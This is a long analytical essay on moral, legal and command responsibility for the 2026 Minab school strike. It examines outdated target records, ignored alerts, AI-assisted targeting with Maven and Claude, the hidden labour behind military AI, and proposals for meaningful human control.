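Causal responsibility for a harm means having contributed to it, and carries no blame by itself. The factory that built the missile contributed to the deaths at Minab, and so did the analyst who first listed the site as a naval facility, probably correctly at the time.

Moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, also requires that the person could have acted differently and either knew about the danger or was at fault for not knowing. An officer who believes a false report that looks sound has an excuse, but that excuse is much weaker if the officer dismissed a warning that the report was years old, even without knowing what the building had become.

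Legal responsibility can fall on a state or on individuals. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, so the United States can owe compensation for an unlawful strike even if no soldier committed a crime. Negligence alone does not make an individual guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, but it is enough for dereliction of duty, a lesser offence under American military law.

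In international criminal law, command responsibility means that commanders are guilty if they knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Militaries ordinarily use the term more broadly, to mean that commanders answer for whatever their units do. In 2017, for example, the US Navy relieved the captain of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* of command after a collision that happened while he was asleep in his cabin.

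### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap arises when nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame for a harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control and predict it. A machine that keeps learning during use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

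Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the argument about minotaurs, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered who or what might be blamed for an atrocity. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, the commander could not control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He held that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for its deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

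The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, but Elish argued that public accounts focused on those errors and neglected the design that had put the crew in that position.

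Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be blamed enough, while Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed. Both can happen in the same case. An organisation that can't easily work out who was responsible has a reason to blame whoever pressed the button.

### How the school stayed on a target list

The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the compound first appears between 2013 and 2016. The naval installation was still less than 100 yards away. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings. The school had a website and was active on social media, and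 Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Outsiders can check all of this without relying on an unnamed official.

Accounts of the American records are harder to check. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

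That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both MIDB and its planned replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the system. An earlier warning sign came in Syria in the mid-2010s, where some target data were 10 or 20 years old.

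*The New York Times* reported that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dates from about 2019, when the wall had been standing for at least three years. If the image was sharp enough, it should have shown that the building was no longer part of the compound, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Somebody apparently had an image that didn't match the record, and either missed the difference or didn't correct the record.

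A decision made in Washington may have made matters worse by moving poorly maintained files up the list when staff had little time to look at them. The New York Times (2026) reports that President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority, to stop it interfering with commerce in the region. The DIA had historically paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy.

### The last checks before the strike

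US Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. That is an opinion about what competent officers would do, and it doesn't show whether the vetting took place. If the agencies did vet the site, the procedure would look worse, because they missed a school that had its own website.

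Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another check, in which human reviewers look over each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. By common practice, reviewers who notice an anomaly can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. The obvious weakness is that software that is good at finding changes examines a site only after a person has noticed something odd. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

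CNN's sources gave a more damaging account in July. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three people told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike.

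In September Bloomberg described the findings of the unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the inquiry cited outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence.

*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that the inquiry also blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Congress had created a Pentagon office for this purpose, and in early 2025 news organisations reported that the department planned to close it. Such staff help planners identify civilians and protected places near a target, and help investigate when a strike goes wrong. Checking public sources for schools beside a military compound is a natural task for them, and the cuts left fewer people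 to do it, though nobody can show that a larger staff would have found the school.

The opening day was also exceptionally busy. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI compressed processes that once took hours or days into seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). But the United States and Israel partly created the time pressure themselves, because they decided when to start the war.

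These accounts do not fully agree. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If CNN's sources are right, however, the software had warned officials that their information was old. It is also odd that staff expected Maven to raise an alarm if the target-development platform was already raising one. Perhaps people were using different screens, or the warnings did not pass between the two systems. Or there may have been so many old files that people stopped reading the alerts.

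### Humans, AI or both

Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike, when many critics were already blaming AI. Albergotti argues that the site was targeted deliberately and that people had probably put it on a list compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The people who maintained the list missed changes in satellite images and failed to use public information. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts.

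Most of the history that has emerged since supports the first part. The wrong listing was older than Maven's current role, and an analyst's note went missing for reasons unrelated to machine learning. But many of Albergotti's details come from former officials describing how such strikes normally work, so they do not establish what happened to this target in the two days before the strike.

The claim that AI would have caught the mistake is weaker. It holds for a system that somebody has set up to search the web and compare recent images, but a system that relies on the same outdated database will repeat the error faster. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that "simply copies current military tasks" can speed up that kind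 of error.

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This does not contradict the claim that people had listed it years earlier, since "recommended" could mean little more than that the software took the site from an existing list, ranked it highly and showed it to an officer. Reports conflict on Claude's role. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas *The New York Times* reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web.

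Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. That could be correct if "fault" means a malfunction, because Maven may have displayed exactly what the military's database contained, but the design could still have been inadequate. A screen that presented a seven-year-old record in the same way as one from yesterday would work as built but hide the record's age, which the user badly needs to know. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that because software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily have "outsized" effects.

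David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is quite likely right, and his view fits every version of events described so far, but it doesn't explain why the person made that decision.

People decided to rely on the software, and how much they relied on it affected how carefully they checked, so "humans, not AI" is a false choice for a mistake like this. The IBTimes UK headline has the opposite problem. It says the Pentagon blames an AI system, but the summary beneath it lists several causes from a review that the Pentagon has not published.

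### Who could be blamed, and for what

A common reply to the idea of a responsibility gap is that many people were each partly at fault. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible, but that does not mean nobody is. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper about government officials. The table lists the main candidates for responsibility at Minab. It relies largely on anonymous accounts, and the defences are arguments these people could make, not statements they have made.

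| Who | Possible failure | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who wrote the 2019 note | Used a tool with no link to the target database | Reported the change, and may not have known that the note would go no further |
| Later reviewers | Left the old listing in place | Worked from the records and images they had |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Still relied on a largely manual, poorly connected database years after auditors' warnings | A replacement was under way and other countries had priority |
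| Central Command | Ignored alerts; may not have requested vetting | Trusted the agencies' intelligence, with many targets to prepare |
| Officials who cut civilian-harm staff | Removed people who might have found the school | Nobody can prove that they would have found it |
| Palantir | May have given users no effective warning about old records | Displayed the data it received and built what the customer ordered |

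Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to assign. If the analyst's note had reached the database, or a reviewer had corrected the listing, or officials had acted on the alerts, the missile would probably not have hit the school, so each failure was a cause. These causes don't divide into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and finding another does not make the others smaller. It is uncertain whether the Maven software was also a cause. It was if the site would have stayed off that day's list without Maven's recommendation, or if staff would have checked the file themselves had they not expected Maven to do it.

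Moral responsibility depends on who could have foreseen the danger, so it tends to fall on people higher in the chain of command. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 listed targets has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a misidentified civilian site. A reviewer of a single target will nearly always be right to expect no such mistake. Someone who waives the check for the whole list faces about a 63 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and can foresee that the policy will probably endanger civilians, even without knowing where. If the claim about "expediency" is accurate, whoever decided to ignore the alerts is more blameworthy than any analyst who missed the wall.

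The analyst who wrote the note deserves the least blame and perhaps some credit. The DIA's failure was slower, but its leaders had years to act. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson said the agency's assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill posts. A commander who lacked enough trained staff may have a partial excuse, and some of the blame would then fall on those who decided how many people to train.

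The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. That is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A conviction would probably depend on what officials knew. In the Galić case, the tribunal accepted that recklessness, meaning consciously taking a serious risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Many lawyers read the International Criminal Court's statute more strictly. Officers who never saw the 2019 note were careless at worst. Officials who read repeated warnings and pressed on to save time would be much closer to recklessness. Whether any officials did so is the most serious legal question, and the answer depends on the accounts of three unnamed people.

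The narrow form of command responsibility may not apply, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, there was no crime for a commander to prevent, although a commander could still be guilty over his or her own decision to attack. The broad form applies even if no one committed a crime. Central Command ran the campaign, so its commander is responsible for it whether or not he had heard of the school. Iran's decision to run a school so close to a naval base does not relieve the attackers of their duty to verify the target.

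### Whether Minab leaves a responsibility gap

Minab is a poor example of the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described. Their arguments apply only to machines whose behaviour people could not foresee or control. The central failure at Minab was an outdated database entry. That failure was predictable, and auditors had flagged problems with the database six years earlier. People also had several chances to stop the strike. On the public evidence, many people meet the conditions for at least some blame.

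A smaller responsibility gap could still exist in this case. Suppose an officer was trained to believe that Maven flags stale intelligence and reasonably relied on this, but Palantir's engineers never promised such a function, or built it and assumed that the military would switch it on. Each side would then have a partial excuse, and neither would be responsible for the missing check. This gap could arise even if the machine had no agency, because it would result from how duties were assigned, and a contract and a training manual could close it.

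The reply about many hands has a drawback too. If each of thirty people made a minor mistake, their faults do not add up to one large one, and a fair system will give each of them a minor penalty. The families of 120 dead children may then reasonably feel that nobody has answered for the deaths. Partly for this reason, armed forces hold commanders answerable for the whole unit, including failures they did not personally cause.

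So far the moral crumple zone has not appeared in its usual form, since no junior officer or analyst has publicly taken the blame. Albergotti's account spreads it across "thousands of people" who gather intelligence and analyse photographs, which is too many to hold any one person responsible. Some of the talk about AI also reverses Elish's idea, because blaming the software can shield the officials who cut staff or ignored alerts. A commander may find it more comfortable to blame a computer system than to admit skipping a check. If the full report names individuals, it will matter whether they waived the checks or just happened to be on shift.

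### An inquiry that the public has not seen

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military knew almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, and the inquiry reportedly found that personnel knew within hours that the site was a school.

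OPB reported in March that the investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. The Pentagon said it had assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. On 19 May Cooper said it was "coming to an end". Egypt Independent reported in July that, according to members of Congress, the general had submitted a first version in April and Central Command had kept it since then. An outside investigator is supposed to prevent a command from judging itself, but the command under investigation could still delay the result.

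CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that leaders had also held off on ordering a standard intelligence review, which would help establish what went wrong. Unless someone ordered it later, the findings that Bloomberg described in September may be incomplete on how the site's record was kept, which seems to have mattered most. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking the causes precisely, including AI's place among them.

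Congress has pressed for answers with little success. In March more than 120 Democratic members asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran, and whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a possible war crime. In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

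The Pentagon has published such findings faster before. After an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, Central Command released a redacted report in under seven months. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital. Many critics thought this far too lenient, but they could read and dispute the reasoning. Nobody outside the government can yet do that for the Minab strike.

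### More of the checking goes to software

The changes under way since the strike give software a larger role in checking targets. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that connecting the databases and adding more AI would reduce errors. One proposal would automatically compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon then moved in this direction by unveiling an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself. MARS is also meant to automate record-keeping that people now do by hand. None of these changes alone would make vetting compulsory or replace the lost civilian-harm staff.

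An automatic comparison is still a sensible idea. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten whose use has changed, and the software catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. People would then have about 59 sites to examine. At half an hour each, that would take roughly 29 hours, which three people on 12-hour shifts could cover. A headquarters that can prepare 1,000 strikes in a day has enough staff for this. The software would also check every site, including those where no reviewer had noticed anything odd.

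The tenth site, which the new check misses, would reach the approving officer with a clean result, so it would look safer to strike than it did before. Someone has to be responsible for what the check misses and for deciding how often people test it against sites whose use they already know.

A village school may not appear on any public map. An enemy could also list a missile store as a school, so if a target matches a school on a map, a person should check it again rather than have it removed automatically. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. He thinks the greater risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", because without such checks a force cannot tell if its new tools are making strikes safer.

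## The human work that the word team leaves out

Most descriptions of a human-machine team would leave out the analyst whose 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the target database. They would also leave out the people who label satellite images, the contractors who connect Maven to new sensors and the lawyers who review targets. Writers on teaming usually picture one operator and one machine. A 2024 essay in the British Army journal Ares & Athena calls this pair the "dyadic interface" and discusses how much trust and affection the machine's design should produce in its operator. The essay also considers military culture and international norms, but it says little about the people who keep the machine working.

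Several scholars think this picture is misleading, though they disagree about whom it leaves out. The sociologist Anthony King focuses mainly on technology companies, and the computer scientist Advait Sarkar on low-paid workers who label data. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman asks how anyone decides where a machine's contribution ends and a person's begins.

### Soldiers and technology companies

*AI, Automation, and War* (King, 2025) draws on interviews with 126 people in armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies in the United States, Britain and Israel. King argues that AI will not replace commanders or soldiers. Armed forces use it to process more data than people could, mainly for planning, targeting and cyber operations. To do this, they have brought civilian technologists into their headquarters. According to a reader's summary, King calls the result "not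 human-machine teaming but military-tech teaming".

An earlier article, *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024), sets out much of the reasoning. AI finds patterns in data, but the patterns are only useful if somebody has collected suitable data and adapted the algorithms to the problem. Armed forces don't have enough people who can do this, so they depend on companies. Company staff must work close to the officers because the data and the questions keep changing. King concludes that the important new partnership is between soldiers and technologists, who use the software together.

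There is fairly good evidence from the military that headquarters depend on civilians. General Erik Kurilla appointed a civilian chief technology officer at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. His successor, Christopher Donahue, created a data cell of civilian and military specialists and hired Jared Summers, a former Exxon executive, as technology chief. The corps sent a forward headquarters to Germany in 2022 to support Ukraine. King writes that even with these specialists, the corps could not process all the data it needed without Palantir.

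King's most dramatic example is weaker evidence. On 1 May 2022 a Ukrainian strike hit a Russian headquarters near Izyum while General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, was visiting. King thinks American targeting support probably led to the strike, but he reconstructs this partly from press reports because the process is still classified. The case cannot show how much the software or the contractors contributed.

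King's other case is the British Army's mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. Engineers from 8 Engineer Brigade combined health records, waste-water samples and population data with help from university scientists. They drew a "neglect map" of people who had gone longest without a testing site within a 15-minute walk, and found that the first sites had favoured richer areas. King concedes that the brigade did not routinely use machine learning. The case supports his point about civilian expertise, but it suggests that the army's dependence on that expertise comes from working with large amounts of data, with or without AI.

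King's weakest premise now is that AI is a data-processing aid. An AI agent that breaks a task into steps, writes its own code and revises a plan does more than help people process data. According to the University of Exeter, the defence researcher Simona Soare suggested at the book's launch that AI might soon filter information so thoroughly that it would shape, or even determine, how a commander thinks. King's organisational argument could still hold, because a more capable model still needs access to military data and people to connect it.

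Amer Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, raises a more serious problem. King himself reports that Lavender produced 428 targets a day in Gaza. At the reported 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in under two and a half hours. King treats deference to AI as "a collective human choice". Alnajar replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight, and he seems right. King's research identifies the people who make targeting software work, but it does not show that any of them judged a particular strike.

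### The people who label the data

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, argues that calling AI software a collaborator credits it with work done by data labellers, who supply the examples from which most AI systems learn. Their work takes judgement and sometimes professional expertise, but many receive low pay and no credit. With ordinary software, by contrast, the programmer who makes the tool and the user who works with it are both paid and credited. Sarkar would call AI software a tool or an instrument.

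He compares AI to the automat, a kind of American restaurant where customers bought meals from a wall of coin-operated machines. Cooks, dishwashers and waiters worked out of sight behind the wall.

Sarkar's evidence is civilian. He cites an Indian labelling company that paid new staff about $200 a month, and Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful text for ChatGPT's filters. There is some military evidence that AI depends on this kind of labour. The encyclopaedia entry *Project Maven* records that people had labelled 150,000 images by hand for the programme by December 2017, with a million expected by January. At one minute per image, labelling a million would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google, then a Maven contractor, had used gig workers who were not told what the work was for to label some of the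 images.

The premise about pay is harder to apply to Maven today. Labelling classified images requires people with security clearances, who presumably earn more than the workers Sarkar describes. Newer models also learn a great deal from unlabelled pictures and text, so labelling is a smaller part of their training.

For a headquarters, the more pressing concern is that a labeller's doubts can be lost before they reach the analyst. Sarkar notes that some platforms let employers reject a worker's labels and refuse payment, with little chance of appeal. This gives workers a strong reason to follow even poor instructions. Suppose the instructions tell labellers to mark every long covered lorry as a possible missile launcher. A labeller who thinks most of the lorries are carrying furniture will mark them anyway, and the analyst who later sees a yellow box will not know about the doubt.

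Sarkar's remedy doesn't follow very well from his argument. People who call a camera a tool seldom think about who ground the lens, and an officer who calls Maven a tool is no more likely to think about labellers than one who calls it a teammate. "Tool" is a better word for denying that software deserves credit, but crediting the labellers would require somebody to record who they were and what instructions they had.

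### Where one contribution ends and another begins

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman filmed pairs of people at Xerox as they tried to use a photocopier with a computerised help system. She wrote up each session in four columns: the users' actions that the machine could not detect, the actions it could detect, what the machine displayed, and the designers' reasons for that display.

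The machine could detect that somebody had pressed a button, but not that the users were puzzling over an instruction. If a wrong action produced the expected sensor reading, the help system gave its next instruction, and the users took this as a sign that they had been right.

In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Suchman argued that people draw the line between human and machine contributions when they decide what to count, and that they could draw it elsewhere. She still saw people and machines as different, because they have access to different things, as the copier showed. She also held that whoever draws the line should answer for where it falls.

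An officer could describe a yellow box on Maven's map as the machine's detection. A wider description would include the person who labelled similar vehicles, the engineer who trained the model and the analyst who corrected its mistakes last month. Both descriptions can be accurate. The short one is enough for telling a colleague where to look on the map, but an inquiry into a wrongful strike would need the wider one.

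Suchman's central evidence is civilian too. She applied her ideas to Project Maven in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), where she distinguished hitting a chosen point accurately from correctly identifying who or what is there. She argued that better object detection does not determine who is a legitimate target. This conceptual argument concerns the programme's stated aims and doesn't depend on observing a headquarters at work. Her claim about drawing lines would hold for any joint task, but only fieldwork could show where officers draw them.

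### What has to happen before a recommendation appears

A list of the work behind one recommended target would include at least the following.

| Work | Who does it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling imagery | Contract workers and analysts | Poor instructions produce the same error thousands of times |
| Maintaining target records | Intelligence agencies | The software ranks a site by an old description |
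| Connecting data and software | Contractors and military technicians | A warning in one system never reaches another |
| Testing and tuning | Developers, testers and soldiers who report faults | Accuracy drops in new conditions and nobody notices |
| Training and support | Company engineers placed with units | Users expect a function that the software lacks |
| Legal review | Military lawyers | The lawyer sees too little or has too little time |

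The most detailed account of the middle rows is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises ran from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise.

At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal recruited the companies and replaced them when necessary, and another company ran continuous tests. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what annoyed them. Some Palantir engineers also went with the corps on deployments abroad.

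The soldiers also did development work. When the weather changed and an algorithm became less accurate, they noticed the problem and worked with the developers to correct it. At other times they switched algorithms off. Someone who saw only the improved detector might credit the machine alone for accuracy that came partly from the soldiers' work.

Some of the work was also unpaid, so the Pentagon's spending on Maven understates the labour that went into it. Companies told Probasco's team that they had started before a contract was final, spent their own research money or accepted a loss. She takes this as evidence against the prejudice that contractors care only about money. Commercial motives may still have played a part, since Maven later became a very large contract for Palantir.

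In the essay collection *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Marijn Hoijtink argues that this way of working blurs the line between developing software and using it. She warns that militaries can field risky technology faster by calling it an experiment, and can excuse a failure as a lesson for the next experiment. A 90-day cycle also means that an officer who learned the software's weaknesses in spring may be using a version with different weaknesses by autumn.

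*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) uses the term "integrators" for the people who work between developers and users to keep such arrangements running. They tell developers how a headquarters will use a system, teach users what its output means, fit the system into existing procedures and plan for when it has to be shut down. Few people notice integrators when they do the job well. When something fails, Müller and colleagues write, people usually blame the design or the user.

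Müller and colleagues illustrate the problem with Japanese naval codes in 1942. American codebreakers suspected that "AF" stood for Midway Island, so they arranged a false message saying that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to poor integration, because better-trained users would have followed a protocol with several codewords for the same place.

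Their argument is conceptual and concerns decisions to go to war, so it offers no direct evidence about targeting. But it fits part of what reportedly went wrong before the Minab strike, when some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. An integrator's job includes finding and correcting such mistaken expectations. Targeting decisions should be easier to check than decisions to go to war, because investigators can often find out whether a building was what the target folder described, while nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had not gone to war.

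AI may take over some of this hidden work. CSIS notes that coding agents now do most of the software development at many technology companies, under engineers' supervision. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers have said whether this is true of Maven. If it is, fewer people may contribute to each recommendation, and an engineer might approve an agent's code much as an analyst approves a yellow box.

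### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency, which CSIS and others repeat, also comes from Probasco's study. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, with "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, she wrote, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

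The 20 people were members of a cell, while the 2,000 were people whose work benefited a cell, a much looser description. Probasco gives no source for the larger figure. It may include everyone in an air operations centre, many of whom would have been planning refuelling, managing airspace or forecasting the weather.

The original claim did not specify what kind of support staff it meant, but later versions did. A web page for CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024) says the corps can now do the job with "two thousand fewer servicemembers". *Integrated AI*, a report about Palantir, quotes Chad Wahlquist, one of the company's architects, who refers instead to 2,000 people in intelligence.

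The smaller figure, 20 people, also leaves people out. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes a corps exercise in which a fusion cell in North Carolina sent targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired on them. The cell also worked through an air operations centre, and a B-52 bomber dropped live weapons on a range. The 20 presumably did not include the gunners, the aircrew, the centre's staff or the companies' engineers.

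As a rough estimate, suppose each of the 21 companies had ten people working full time on the system. Adding the 20 people in the cell makes 230, about a ninth of the 2,000 in 2003. With 70 companies, the total would be 720, more than a third. This comparison is unfair to the corps, because the engineers' work also served other units and the 2003 figure probably leaves out the companies that built that cell's software. But if only 200 of the 2,000 people in 2003 did comparable work, the saving would disappear even with 21 companies.

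Probasco also does not say whether "performance" here means speed, number of targets or accuracy. The 2003 cell was fighting a war against an enemy that moved and hid, while the corps was firing at practice targets. The claim is decent evidence that fewer people in a headquarters can now handle the same flow of targets, but it doesn't establish how many people the whole process needs.

Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. Twenty people working separately could spend 72 seconds on each decision. A Field Artillery Association article describes a "1,000 decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023 as a way to check that the corps's data were ready. This is worth testing, but data can arrive on time and still lead to a bad decision. The article also reports that the software helped staff review and approve a sensitive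 target within two hours. People still did the reviewing, which again raises the question of what they had time to check.

### When a supplier sets limits

A company that supplies an AI model can also influence what a headquarters is able to do. The contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 restricted the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. During a renegotiation in 2026, CSIS reports, the Pentagon asked the company to drop those restrictions and permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

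The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required other suppliers to remove Claude from products they used in their Pentagon work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also signed contracts with restrictions on use, which the Pentagon was trying to remove.

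Both sides have a reasonable case. The Pentagon can argue that voters and courts hold the government to account, that the law already limits what it may do, and that a commander should not have to consult a supplier's terms during an operation. A supplier can answer that it knows better than its customers where its model is unreliable, that the law may lag behind the technology, and that the Pentagon accepted the restrictions when it signed the contract.

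Neither restriction covered the ordinary use of Maven, in which people approve the targets that software recommends. But the dispute threatened to take away a model that the headquarters' software already used. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defence for research and engineering, said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". He added that he could not simply turn on another model, because integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work. Palantir says its software can run many different models. Both statements could be true, because even if the software accepts a new model easily, people still have to secure it, test it and learn how it behaves.

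Anthropic had its own aims and some influence over which tools officers would have, but no authority over any strike. The company in turn depended on the Pentagon, which could threaten its business with every other military supplier. A diagram of one officer and one machine leaves out both kinds of pressure.

Suppliers can also use their influence to sell more. The Brennan Center's *The Business of Military AI* warns that industry leaders are gaining a larger role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. A company that helps write the test for its own product has a clearer conflict of interest than one that gives up sales by restricting how customers use it. This conflict is also harder for outsiders to notice, because it does not usually lead to a public dispute.

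### In defence of the word

Much of the staff time that AI saves is a real saving. Critics sometimes imply that AI merely moves work from officers to people nobody sees, but that is true only of some tasks. Before Maven, analysts spent most of their time collecting data from separate systems. Suppose an engineer needs 1,000 hours to connect two of those systems, and the connection saves each of 20 analysts half an hour a day. Together the analysts save ten hours a day, so they recover the engineer's time in 100 days. After that, the net saving is ten hours a day minus the time spent on maintenance. Labelling can also save time overall, since a model trained on one set of images can scan millions of others.

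A writer can also call software a teammate without claiming that it is anyone's equal. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, King rejects the idea that machines are on "an equal footing" with people. The National Academies committee explicitly allowed for members with unequal ability and authority, so his objection does not apply to its definition. RUSI's *Trust in AI* refers to "artificial teammates" and, in the same passage, expects commanders to lead teams drawn from the armed forces, government and civilian life, which suggests that the term need not obscure the people involved.

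The alternative names also leave people out. "Military-tech teaming" draws attention to the Palantir engineer but not to the data labeller or the clerk who updates the target database. No short name could cover everyone, and "human-machine team" does little harm in everyday use.

The word "team" does more harm when somebody uses it to plan a headquarters. A general who cuts a targeting staff to 20 because 20 people were enough in an exercise needs to know whether the software company's engineers will come too. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of King's work draws attention to the precarious position of these civilians. Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is debatable how close an engineer comes to that by adjusting targeting software during a battle. The engineers may also decide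 that the job has become too dangerous, and they can usually resign, whereas a commander can order soldiers to stay.

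## Proposals for keeping human judgement in the command task

Critics of AI targeting usually ask for "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises the system as it runs and can step in. Some military researchers would replace this with "meaningful human command". An officer would set the purpose and limits beforehand, and the system would act within them.

### Control and command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) defines meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees what a system does and can intervene. There is no agreed definition, but two earlier reviews cited in the paper found four common elements. Operators need enough training and clear enough information to make informed decisions. They also need the means and time to intervene. Developers must test the system well enough for people to rely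 on its behaviour. Somebody must be accountable at every stage, from design to retirement. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

These elements overlap with the conditions for a real decision, but they require more of the equipment and the organisation. A headquarters can meet the intervention requirement fairly easily at the last step, when an officer can decline to order a strike, but much less easily while software is filtering and ranking.

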